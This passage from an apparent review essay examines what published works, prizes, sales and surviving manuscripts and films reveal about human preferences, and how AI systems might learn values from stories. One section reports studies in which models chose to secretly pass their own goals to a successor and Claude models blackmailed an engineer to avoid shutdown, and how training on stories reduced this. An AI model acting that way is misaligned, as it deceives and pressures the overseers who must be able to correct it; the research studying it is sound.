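For upvotes on Reddit stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, so the articulable share is 57%.

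This share would be too low if the researchers had missed some good criteria. They searched for criteria with four methods and estimated, from the rate of new discoveries, that even an unlimited search would raise the score on the Reddit stories only to about 0.668. The share would also be too low if the trained model relied on cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. The researchers looked for such cues and corrected for them. They estimated that removing every one would lower the trained model's score on the Reddit stories to about 0.73. If the score for the written criteria stayed the same, the articulable share would rise to 72%. The share therefore depends a lot on which cues one excludes.

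For academic papers, written criteria captured 64% of what the trained model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. These differences are small, but across the fields, expert juries' choices were the easiest to put into words, followed by gatekeepers' choices and then community votes. For lists of the best short fiction, the criteria did as well as the trained model.

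Judgments that involved more people were generally harder to put into words (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues suggest that large groups develop shared norms that change too often for anyone to write down. A simpler explanation may be that a jury usually has to agree on a winner and may have to defend its choice, so its members have an incentive to pick works they can give reasons for. The thousands of researchers who cite a paper never have to explain their choices to one another.

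A developer's choice between written criteria and a trained model matters a good deal. When the two disagreed about which paper was most cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the written criteria. It was right 2.1 times as often about acceptances and 1.3 times as often about papers that a conference highlighted.

To find out what the criteria missed, two people read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria. Many were clearly written, had a surprise at the end or did something new. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define precisely enough for a language model to score. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that everything the criteria missed is taste.

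People may select for something other than correctness even when correctness can be checked. On a maths question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answer the site would record as accepted. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, scored about 0.65. Most of the answers may have been correct, in which case correctness couldn't distinguish between them.

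The researchers also ranked the criteria twice, by how well they predicted citations and by how well they predicted prizes. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So prize juries and citing authors want partly different things from a paper. If a developer combined prizes, acceptances and citations into a single measure of quality, a reward model trained on it might match nobody's preferences.

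### Whose books do publishers accept?

An academic reviewer loses nothing if nobody reads a paper she recommended, but a publisher that accepts a novel pays for it and then has to sell it. Its choices therefore depend on its beliefs about who buys books.

The literary scholar Richard Jean So has studied whose books the major American publishers accept. According to The Nation's *The History of Publishing Is a History of Racial Inequality*, white authors wrote 95% of the books in his data from 1950 to 2018, and 89% of those from 2018. The data cover English-language fiction from large publishing houses. They include only titles that have a digital edition and that at least ten libraries hold (BookBrowse, 2020). He notes that small publishers such as Graywolf, which emphasise diversity, look very different. For comparison, about a quarter of regular adult readers in the United States are people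 of colour, according to a government estimate in PEN America's *Reading Between the Lines* (2022).

These figures show a large inequality, but not how strongly publishers preferred white authors, because we don't know how many manuscripts writers of colour submitted. The later fall in white authors' share, from 88% in 2019 to 75% in 2023, is more revealing. In The Atlantic's *Has the DEI Backlash Come for Publishing?* (2024), So and Dan Sinykin found this fall among 1,730 novels that four of the largest publishers released over those years.

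Novels take a long time to write, so the candidate pool probably changed much less than that. If it didn't change at all, a novel's chance of being published if its writer was a person of colour, relative to its chance if the writer was white, rose by a factor of about 2.4. On the scale of the earlier magazine example, this is a change in reward of 0.89, nearly as large as the editor's preference for elegies over mysteries. Agents may have submitted more novels by writers of colour once they saw that publishers wanted them. If so, publishers' own choices changed less.

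At least part of what changed was publishers' forecast of what readers would buy, so the change doesn't show that editors began to enjoy different books. It came after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, when demand for books by Black authors rose sharply and publishing staff protested against racism in the industry. Before then, according to one literary agent, editors often turned down such books by saying they didn't know how to sell them widely. The industry assumed its main customers were white women between 35 and 60. After 2020, the same agent noticed "an awareness of a market for writers of color".

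Publishers forecast a book's sales largely from comparable books published in the previous few years. According to one study So and Sinykin cite, white authors wrote more than 95% of the 500 books publishers used most often for comparison between 2013 and 2019. A new kind of book has few successful predecessors, partly because publishers rejected earlier attempts. A reward model trained on published novels would also have few examples of such books to learn from.

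A pessimistic forecast can also cause the poor sales it predicts. According to So and Sinykin, some publishers announced books by writers of colour with fanfare, spent too little on marketing them, and then treated the disappointing sales as evidence that readers weren't interested. The main source of American sales figures undercounts Black readers, because many of them buy from shops it doesn't cover. Sales data would therefore only partly correct the publishers' mistakes.

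Prize juries chose differently from publishers. AJ+'s *The Racial Divide in Publishing* reports that writers of colour had written more than half of the ten most recent winners of the National Book Award for fiction, at a time when they accounted for 11% of new books. Ten winners is a very small sample, and juries could choose only among books that publishers had already accepted. Still, a reader would get a very different impression of American fiction from its prizes than from publishers' catalogues.

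### Hits that gatekeepers would have missed

Ideally, we would test a gatekeeper's forecasts by seeing how the rejected works would have done. Something close to this test occurred in music when cheap recording and online distribution let musicians release songs without a major label. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel's *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018) examines 2000 to 2008, when the number of new releases roughly tripled.

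Aguiar and Waldfogel found that success was hard to predict, and that listeners gained many times more from the extra releases than they would have if the labels' forecasts had been perfect. If labels often guess wrong, some of the extra songs will be hits, whereas with perfect forecasts each would be less popular than anything the labels had already chosen to release.

If a kind of song is missing from the record of the 1990s, that is therefore weak evidence that listeners didn't want it. Labels could have missed such songs without having poor taste. In Salganik and colleagues' experiment, the same song could be a hit in one world and fail in another, so even an excellent judge of songs would have made many wrong predictions.

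### A standard or a forecast?

A gatekeeper may accept a work because it meets her profession's standards or because she expects an audience to want it. The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers answered separate questions about these, scoring each paper for quality and saying whether it was likely to have a major impact. They also recorded how confident they were in their review. Cortes and Lawrence compared all three answers between the two committees and with later citations.

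| What reviewers recorded | Correlation between committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Likely impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The reviewers agreed more about quality than about impact, but their opinions about impact were more closely related to later citations. The question about impact had only two possible answers, which limits how strongly the committees' answers could correlate. The conference used the quality score to select papers, so accepted papers varied less in that score, which tends to weaken its correlation with citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers' confidence was most closely related to citations because reviewers are surer of themselves when a paper is clearly written, and clear papers attract more citations.

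NeurIPS accepted papers largely on their quality scores, so acceptance there is mainly evidence that a paper met a professional standard. It would be a poor substitute for asking researchers which papers they found useful. Acceptance by a large publisher is closer to a forecast about readers, and a developer who wants to know what they enjoy would do better to ask them. This matters most when professionals and the public disagree, as trained writers and general readers did about AI-written fiction.

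Many acceptances reflect a mixture of an editor's own taste and her colleagues' views, and the mixture can vary even for the same editor. Amber Oliver, an editor whom So and Sinykin interviewed, spent years at Harper trying to buy books by writers of colour that she thought were good and would find readers, but her colleagues kept objecting. She then moved to Tiny Reparations, a new imprint where, she recalled, the staff let her trust her own taste. The novels she bought there are much better evidence of what she likes than those she bought at Harper, but a corpus of published fiction would not distinguish between them.

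## Does lasting survival show what people value?

Editors, juries and voters usually judge a work when it is new, and they share the fashions of their day. If people in other countries still read it centuries later, fashion is a much less likely explanation for its appeal. The philosopher David Hume made this argument in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, and envy among people who know a good poet may hurt his reputation. Foreigners and later generations have no such reasons to favour or resent either. Hume's example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite changes of government, religion and language.

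Hume also thought a single reading was poor evidence, because enjoying a fine poem takes calm and attention, and a small distraction can spoil it. Lasting admiration is better evidence because it averages over many readings. Later readers even seem to have corrected one of Hume's own judgments. He thought ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, but *The Pilgrim's Progress* has probably found far more readers since then than Addison's essays.

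Keeping a work also takes labor and materials, so deciding to keep it means choosing it over other uses for them. Before printing, a text lasted only if people went on copying it by hand. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, allow three months for copying a manuscript of about 200 pages. The parchment could also be reused. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, show a piece of a Norse story collection that somebody used to stiffen a bishop's mitre, and other manuscripts became small boxes, tailors' measures and packing for meat. A book that escaped reuse for 600 years may have survived because several people decided it was worth more as a book, or because it was stored somewhere and forgotten.

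Hume's test is about admiration, but a corpus usually contains only the copies that survived. To infer admiration from those copies, we need to know how many works disappeared and why.

### Counting lost stories

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from what remains while ignoring what was lost. Kestemont and colleagues tried to measure it for medieval tales of knights and heroes in six languages, using a method from ecology. Ecologists who survey a forest never see every species, so they estimate the number they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. The researchers treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting.

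They found 799 stories in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these stories, 326 survive in a single copy and 143 in exactly two. A story with one copy left came very close to disappearing. If many more stories have one copy than have two, the number with none is probably large as well. The formula is

lost works ≈ (works in one copy)² ÷ (2 × works in two copies)

This gives 326² ÷ 286, or about 372 lost stories, so roughly 68% of an original 1,170 survive. A related formula estimates how many more manuscripts one would have to find to recover every lost story. By that estimate, 9% of the manuscripts survive.

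| Language | Stories that survive | Estimated share of stories | Estimated share of manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 128 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 222 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 38.6% | 4.9% |

The survival rates are upper limits, because the formula gives the smallest number of lost works that fits the counts. They agree fairly well with an older method, in which historians check how many of the books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist. That method suggests about 7% of ordinary manuscripts survive and about 20% of expensive ones. The higher rate for expensive manuscripts is a reason for caution, since people may have kept an expensive book for its pictures without caring much for the story.

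An Irish story was about twice as likely to survive as an English one, but this doesn't establish that Irish stories were better. Kestemont and colleagues point to how evenly copies were spread across stories. Many French stories had very few copies each, which made them easy to lose, while copies in Ireland and Iceland were spread more evenly.

The importance of copies partly supports Hume. Suppose each manuscript has a 9% chance of surviving, whatever happens to the others. A story with one copy has a 9% chance of surviving, a story with ten has 61%, and a story with fifty has 99%. Even if fires and floods destroy books at random, the most copied stories are the most likely to last. Survival is therefore reasonable evidence that a story was popular in the Middle Ages, as long as its copies weren't all in the same library.

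The method estimates the size of the candidate pool, which someone with only a corpus doesn't know, but it can't recover what the lost stories were about. One could apply the formula separately to different kinds of story, as the researchers did with languages, and get a rough selection probability for each kind, but only where enough examples survive. If every medieval comedy about tax collectors has vanished, we can't tell from the surviving manuscripts that any existed. A selection probability also doesn't distinguish stories people threw away from stories lost in fires.

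### How much could be luck?

Camps and colleagues simulated the copying and loss of French chivalric stories without any differences in quality. At each step, every manuscript has the same chance of being copied and the same chance of being lost. Copying stops after 250 simulated years because of printing, and for another 250 years manuscripts can only be lost. The simulation fits the real record best when a manuscript produces about two copies in its lifetime.

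In that case, 40% to 50% of the stories survive, along with about 1% of the manuscripts. Most of the stories that died out did so early, while they still had few copies, with a half-life of around 30 years. So half the stories could vanish and the rest last for centuries even if medieval readers liked them all equally.

But real copies are more unequally distributed than the simulated ones, and a few stories have far more copies than expected by chance. Camps and colleagues think selection may be part of the explanation, but they also suggest that writers kept making new stories out of old ones, which can produce the same kind of inequality even if readers' preferences play no part.

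They also tested the ecologists' formula on their simulated manuscripts, where they knew the true survival rate, and it overstated survival by a factor of two. The formula may do better on real books, whose copies follow a different pattern. Still, 5.4% and 1% are very different estimates of how many French manuscripts survive, and 5.4% is meant to be an upper limit.

### Films, books and web pages

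There is a nearly complete list of the American silent films that once existed, so no one has to estimate how many there were. *The Survival of American Silent Feature Films* (Pierce, 2013), a survey for the Library of Congress, traced 10,919 features. Only 14% survive complete in their original format. Another 11% are complete but in a foreign version or a smaller format, 5% are incomplete, and the other 70% are apparently lost.

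Pierce concludes that the forces behind the survival of silent films were "economic, not artistic". The best predictor of whether a film survived may be who owned it. About 68% of the silent films MGM made after its founding in 1924 survive, because the studio paid to preserve whatever was left in its vaults. Only about 16% of Fox's survive. Fox's total includes older films, which had longer to decay, but a fire in the 1930s also destroyed most of its early negatives. Universal disposed of nearly all its remaining silent films in 1948.

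Success with critics or audiences did not guarantee that a film would survive. *The Patriot* (1928), a nominee for the Academy Award for best picture, survives only as a fragment and a trailer. *A Daughter of the Gods*, a "million dollar movie" that was reissued three times, is lost. Many cheap westerns exist in immaculate prints because hardly anyone projected them. Popularity led to more copies of manuscripts, but with films it also wore out the existing prints.

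Books can vanish from shops for legal reasons. Jack Valenti, who defended longer copyright before the US Congress, argued that a work nobody owns is an orphan with no one responsible for its life, as Jotwell recounts. Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, tested this with a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles sold new on Amazon and found more books from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Publishers had brought out about eight times as many books in the later decade, according to Heald's figures in The Illusion of More's *Don’t Blame Disposability on Copyright*. If similar numbers are on sale, a book from the 1880s is about eight times as likely to be available. Reading this ratio as a preference would give a reward gap of ln 8, or 2.08, nearly twice the gap for the magazine editor's preference for elegies.

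The blog The Illusion of More objects to Heald's work on the grounds that a random sample will contain too many old books, because anyone may print them and so they have more editions. Heald did try to allow for this. Offering an old book for sale also costs little, so its presence on Amazon doesn't show that anyone buys it. But old hit songs are much easier to find online than old books, and Heald suggests that two court rulings that treated music and books differently may be the reason. People's tastes for old songs and old novels are unlikely to differ in the same way by coincidence.

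Web pages disappear much faster. The Pew Research Center reported in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Pages often vanish because a company closes or reorganises its site, so their loss is weak evidence of whether anyone wanted them. But Pew drew its sample from an archive of past web crawls, so researchers can still read many of the lost pages and compare them with the survivors, which they can't do with the 372 lost stories.

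### Kept because valued, or valued because kept?

Some works last because people valued them, and others last by accident. The actress Mary Pickford sent her films to the Library of Congress in 1946 and paid for their preservation, and 40 of her 48 features survive. In 1966 a Czech archivist dug about 80 silent features, mostly westerns, out of half a metre of chicken droppings on a farm where a travelling cinema owner had stored them.

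People also value some works because someone kept them. The critic Walter Kerr thought the silent comedian Raymond Griffith was as funny as Chaplin, Keaton and Lloyd. Nearly all of those three comedians' films survive, while Kerr could see only three of the nine or ten in which Griffith had starred. This is one critic's opinion, but other critics could hardly check it with so few of Griffith's films available. Pierce remarks that in film history, survival alone can be enough to enter the pantheon.

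The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith made the general argument in *Contingencies of Value* (1988). Once a work has survived, for whatever reason, publishers reprint it, schools teach it and later writers allude to it. The work then helps to form the tastes of readers who grow up with those books. Hume noticed part of this when he wrote that each new admirer of a true poet wins over others. He thought good judgment spread this way, but mistaken judgment could too. London's admiration for Homer was never independent of Rome's, whereas each of the eight worlds in the music experiment started with no downloads.

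Franco Moretti's *The Slaughterhouse of Literature* (2000) gives readers a larger role in deciding which books survive. He estimates that even a generous list of the nineteenth-century British novels people still study would cover only about 0.5% of those published. In his view, ordinary readers made most of that selection early on, and professors largely followed them. He tested the idea on detective stories by reading Arthur Conan Doyle's forgotten rivals, and found that many of their stories had no clues, or none that a reader could use. Because Moretti included forgotten books, this is better evidence than a study of famous books alone, however many it covered. However, he already knew which author had lasted when he looked for a difference, and Conan Doyle often handled clues badly himself. Moretti's account and Herrnstein Smith's could both be right, his for a book's first decade and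 hers for the century after it.

If people independently rediscovered a work many times, that would be stronger evidence that they valued it, but we can't measure this by counting copies. At least 17 archives hold copies of *The Phantom of the Opera* (1925) that all descend from one print, recognisable by the decay in a single scene, so they all exist because of one rescue. *Beau Brummel* (1924) survives in four different original copies, which is better evidence that several people wanted to keep it. Manuscript scholars similarly use shared copying errors to work out which books descend from which. A developer could look for shared flaws in digital texts before treating each copy as separate evidence of value.

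Survival is also better evidence of what people value when archivists disagree about what to keep. Iris Barry, who chose films for the Museum of Modern Art, disliked King Vidor's *The Crowd* and didn't acquire it. James Card of George Eastman House, another archive, deliberately collected what her museum had passed over, and got a print in 1952. A film that both of them had wanted would have met two different standards.

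Works that survived by accident may be the most useful, because nobody chose them for their reputation. One could show audiences films from the chicken farm alongside famous films of the same type and year, without saying which were which. If audiences liked the famous films no better, their fame would seem to result from their survival. But a cinema owner had chosen to show the farm's films, so they aren't a random sample of everything made.

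### The preferences of dead keepers

Even the people who kept a work because they valued it may have been very unlike anyone alive now. A medieval French romance reached us through patrons who could pay for months of a scribe's time, and then through collectors and librarians. Most medieval people could neither read nor buy it, and the stories they told aloud left no manuscripts to count.

Hume would not have minded that only a few people decided which works to keep, because he thought most people judge art badly. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of rare critics with practice, good sense and no prejudice. But he accepted that some differences between readers are nobody's fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Comedy from one country is often hard to enjoy in another. Hume himself couldn't warm to Homer's rough heroes because he found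 their morals repellent. So even the lasting admiration for Homer, Hume's best example, doesn't show what a particular reader will like.

To learn what living people value, a developer would need evidence of what they do with the works that survive, such as which old novels they borrow and finish. That evidence would still cover only works that earlier people kept. It couldn't show whether readers today would borrow a romance whose manuscript was made into a bishop's mitre.

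## Do published works show what people want, or what they depict and admire?

Wanting to read a work, endorsing what it shows and wanting those things to happen are separate attitudes. Someone who finishes a murder mystery in two evenings has shown that she wanted to read it, but not that she approves of murder or wants one to happen. A reader may enjoy a book about a firefighter who died in a rescue, and admire him, without wanting anyone to die in a fire. She may also want something she doesn't enjoy reading about, such as a tax refund.

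Sales, votes and reading time are mainly evidence of what people want to read. A developer who wants a model to write enjoyable mysteries needs little other evidence. But if the model will book trips or run a pharmacy, its reward function has to score real events, and an event that readers love in a novel may be terrible in real life.

How often something appears in print is even less useful as evidence of what people want. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) found that "murdered" was more common than "breathed" in a very large collection of text. Writers report what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted.

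Works contain evidence of what their authors approve of. In most mysteries, the neighbours are horrified, the detective is likeable and the murderer gets caught. But to use this evidence, a system would have to recognise irony, as in Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, whose narrator calmly recommends eating the children of the poor. It would also have to know the conventions of the time. From 1934 to 1968, Hollywood's Production Code forbade films to side with criminals, so a gangster's punishment in a film of that period may reflect only what the censors required.

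### Learning good behaviour from stories

Riedl and Harrison's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) argues that a machine that understood stories could learn the values "tacitly held by the culture" that produced them. The usual alternative was to have people demonstrate good behaviour. Harrison said in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that this would take a great many demonstrations, whereas stories are plentiful.

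Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl's system, Quixote, depends on an earlier program called Scheherazade, which takes many short accounts of a familiar event, such as a trip to the pharmacy, and works out which steps usually occur and in what order. Quixote converts this outline into a reward signal for an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Learning from Stories*, they tried the method in a small simulated environment called Pharmacy World. An agent whose only goal is to fetch medicine quickly has an incentive to steal it, but the reward from the stories gives it an incentive to wait in line and pay.

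Quixote rewards the agent for acting like the protagonist and not like the antagonist, as Innovation Toronto's article of the same name explains. This works for simple accounts of how an errand normally goes. It would fail on a lot of published fiction. The protagonist of *Crime and Punishment*, for example, kills a pawnbroker with an axe. The usual course of events isn't always good either. Riedl's group had earlier used Scheherazade to learn the steps of a bank robbery. Someone therefore has to pick stories worth imitating, which are much scarcer than stories in general.

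In the later paper *Learning Norms from Stories*, Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl (2020) trained classifiers on *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip from an American children's magazine. Two boys face the same situation, and Goofus behaves badly while Gallant behaves well. The boys' names serve as labels, so nobody has to add any. The strip also pairs each example of good behavior with one of bad behavior, which most published works don't do. But its creators meant it to teach manners, and few works for adults are so clear about whom the reader should copy.

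In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li, Frazier and Riedl (2020) then used a classifier of this kind to retrain GPT-2. The retrained model wrote 27% to 61% fewer descriptions of unacceptable behaviour, depending on the dataset. That is an improvement if the model is going to give advice, but it would make the model worse at writing crime fiction.

### What models learn from stories about AI

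In pretraining, large language models learn to predict text, including stories of every kind, and nobody labels the villains. The writers who created HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, didn't want anyone to build it. If a model mainly learns from such stories how AI systems behave, a story meant as a warning could make the behavior it warns against more likely.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, changing only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile robots and similar characters. The other two received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The synthetic documents included news articles, research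 papers and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

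| Text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made the model choose better, so what people write about AI apparently makes models behave somewhat worse. But the extra documents about bad behaviour had little effect, and none on the questions they didn't cover. Guessing would score 50%, so even the worst version had no clear overall tendency to choose badly. The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, but they were also very direct. For each question they covered, about 2,800 documents described an AI system that faced a similar situation, chose well and had a reason for doing so.

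The benefit persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on documents about good AI systems chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that further training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

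Anthropic found something similar in its own models. In one test, an AI system learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude models from 2025 often blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI system in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because the model's safety training had been about how Claude behaves.

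They therefore trained models on new stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described difficult everyday conversations, including what the AI character was thinking. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

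Another of their experiments suggests that it matters whether a text includes the reasoning behind an action. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system declined to do something unethical, and Claude's rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI system in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. If published works have the same effect, a novel that explains why its heroine refuses a bribe would teach a model more than a news report that only mentions the refusal.

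Both teams chose what their texts should show, then had AI models write them. The experiments are good evidence that depictions influence a model, but the values that Anthropic's stories conveyed came from its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know whether the stories needed their particular content or whether any story about a kind AI would have worked. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, gave a less encouraging report that attempts to shape Claude's character had often affected only a narrow range of situations.

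### Public statements and private wishes

Even when an author clearly endorses something in print, she may not mean it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People do this when they praise a film they found dull because its director is at the table, or when they display a slogan they despise.

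Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the revolutions in Eastern Europe, shows how badly a public record can mislead. Imagine ten people who dislike their government. Each will say so publicly once a certain percentage of the ten already do, and their thresholds are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Only the first person speaks out, and that 10% isn't enough for anyone else to join. Suppose the second person's threshold drops from 20% to 10%. She joins in, the total reaches 20%, the third person joins, and so on until nine of the ten oppose the government openly. Dissent in a corpus of their public statements would rise from 10% to 90% because one person became slightly bolder. In a real revolution, the later record can mislead too, since former supporters of the old government may think it wise to denounce it.

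Evidence from private answers suggests that what people say in public can differ greatly from what they think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. The vast majority privately supported women's right to work outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many other men did. After learning the true level of support, men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, so the private answers seem to have been sincere. A model trained on what these men said in public might well have underestimated their support too.

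People also post about the more flattering parts of their lives. In *Don't Let Facebook Make You Miserable* (2017), the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz writes that Americans spend about six times as long washing dishes as playing golf, but tweet about golf roughly twice as often. The most common ways to complete "my husband is" include "the best" and "so cute" on social media and "a jerk" and "mean" in Google searches, though "amazing" appears on both lists.

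Searches aren't a reliable record of private feelings either, because a woman who is happy with her husband has little reason to search for anything about him. Searches therefore make problems look more common than they are, while social media makes them look less common. The difference is still useful because it shows which subjects people are reluctant to discuss in public.

### In defence of ideals

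A woman who types "my husband is a jerk" at two in the morning may mean it less than the affectionate post she writes on their anniversary. She has had time to think about the post and might endorse it on reflection, even if it leaves out a lot. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished what people want from what they want to want. For example, someone who craves a cigarette may wish she didn't. She might mention that wish in a diary or memoir, but her receipts would show only the craving.

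Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that the way people write about their experiences may sometimes be more informative about their preferences than their behaviour, which is subject to temptation and inattention. They mention Jane Austen's portraits of marriage, online discussions of career regret, and obituaries, which rarely praise people for time spent scrolling through their phones.

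This is a good argument for a system that helps people with large decisions, such as whether to move abroad for a job. It is weaker for a system that recommends something to watch tonight, because people who admire documentaries may still want a comedy after work. Reflection also doesn't remove social pressure. Relatives usually write obituaries, following the conventions of the form, and may praise a devotion to family that the subject never felt. And plenty of published writing involves no more reflection than a late-night search.

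Ideals are also hard to express as a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption that AI should aim to satisfy preferences. In their view, preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values when they face a choice. Some values may not trade off against each other at a fixed rate, and a single reward number would misrepresent them. They suggest that a system should learn the concepts, such as kindness and cruelty, that people use to evaluate things.

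Suppose a nurse in a novel hides a diagnosis from a frightened patient. A system that fits a reward function would conclude that she ranked lying above telling the truth. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, the system would try to learn what the characters count as kind or honest, and how the nurse weighed kindness against honesty or failed to. It would also look for what people expect of nurses in general, because under this approach each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people affected. A corpus could show what people have expected of nurses in the past, but it can't replace that negotiation.

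Villains would also be useful under this approach, because a system could learn what cruelty is from a cruel character without imitating him or inferring that readers approve of it.

Two of the same researchers helped write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for "thick models of value". It argues that a preference ranking mixes values with fads, social pressure and addiction. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or her family pushed her into it. A thick model would separate values such as love and responsibility from these influences. It would also record why people hold those values, so that a system could apply them in new situations. For example, it might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

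Edelman and colleagues think that writing values down in ordinary language, as companies do in documents like Claude's constitution, is not enough. Such text doesn't specify what a value is or how one value supports another, so a slogan can be mistaken for a value. If a surgeon's memoir says she missed her children's birthdays, a thick model of her values should also extract whether she regrets it, what she thinks the work was for, and whether she or the hospital chose her hours.

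It is hard to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues would include whatever most people recognise as legitimate, but that judgment, like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, can't come from the choices alone. Separating values from tastes can also exclude too much. A fondness for ghost stories is a taste, but a librarian still needs to know about it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical so far.

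Current models don't seem to look for values by default. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine language models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the agent that avoids harm wrote informally and the one that promotes justice wrote formally. Their predictions matched the value rather than the style only 30% of the time. When told to follow the value, the models did so more often, but still less than half the time.

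The examples didn't show whether the user cared about the value or the style, so the models' answers weren't strictly wrong. Published works have the same ambiguity. If popular adventure novels tend to have both brave heroes and sword fights, a system can't tell from their popularity whether readers admire the bravery or the sword fights, though it might be able to tell from a critic's essay on courage.

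### Which life would you prefer?

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether a language model has learned what sort of life people want. They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. They randomly varied details such as income, age at death and whether the job was stressful. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same choices, and it answered either immediately or after reasoning.

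The researchers tested the model before they published the survey's results, so it couldn't have read them. The table shows how often each chooser agreed with a random person about the same pair, and how often it repeated its own answer when asked again. The figures for GPT-5.4 are calculated from the study's correlations.

| Who chose | Agreed with a random person | Gave the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
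| Another person | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, immediately | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% | 94% |

So the model predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did. This is partly because people are inconsistent. The researchers estimate that people answered at random about 30% of the time, and that without this randomness, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in each pair. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

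A harder test is whether the model's answers trade one good thing for another at the same rate as people's. Relative to income, its immediate answers implied a value for a longer life about 45% higher than people's, and a value for avoiding hardship at work about 31% lower. The survey was too small to rule out that these differences were due to chance. After reasoning, the model's answers implied a value for a longer life more than twice the human figure, a difference too large to be chance. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching these trade-offs.

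These results are evidence against the idea that a model just picks whichever story sounds nicer, because changing a person's age at death from 71 to 78 hardly affects the tone. They also give some reassurance about depiction, because the model didn't treat short, violent lives as what people want, even though fiction is full of them.

The study is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from published writing alone. The researchers used only models that had already been trained to follow instructions, partly with human feedback, because a model without that training might not answer consistently. The explicit labels used in that training may explain some of the agreement. The training data could also have included earlier research on how people value income and longevity. The survey recorded what people said about imaginary lives, which may be closer to their ideals than to what they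 would choose in practice.

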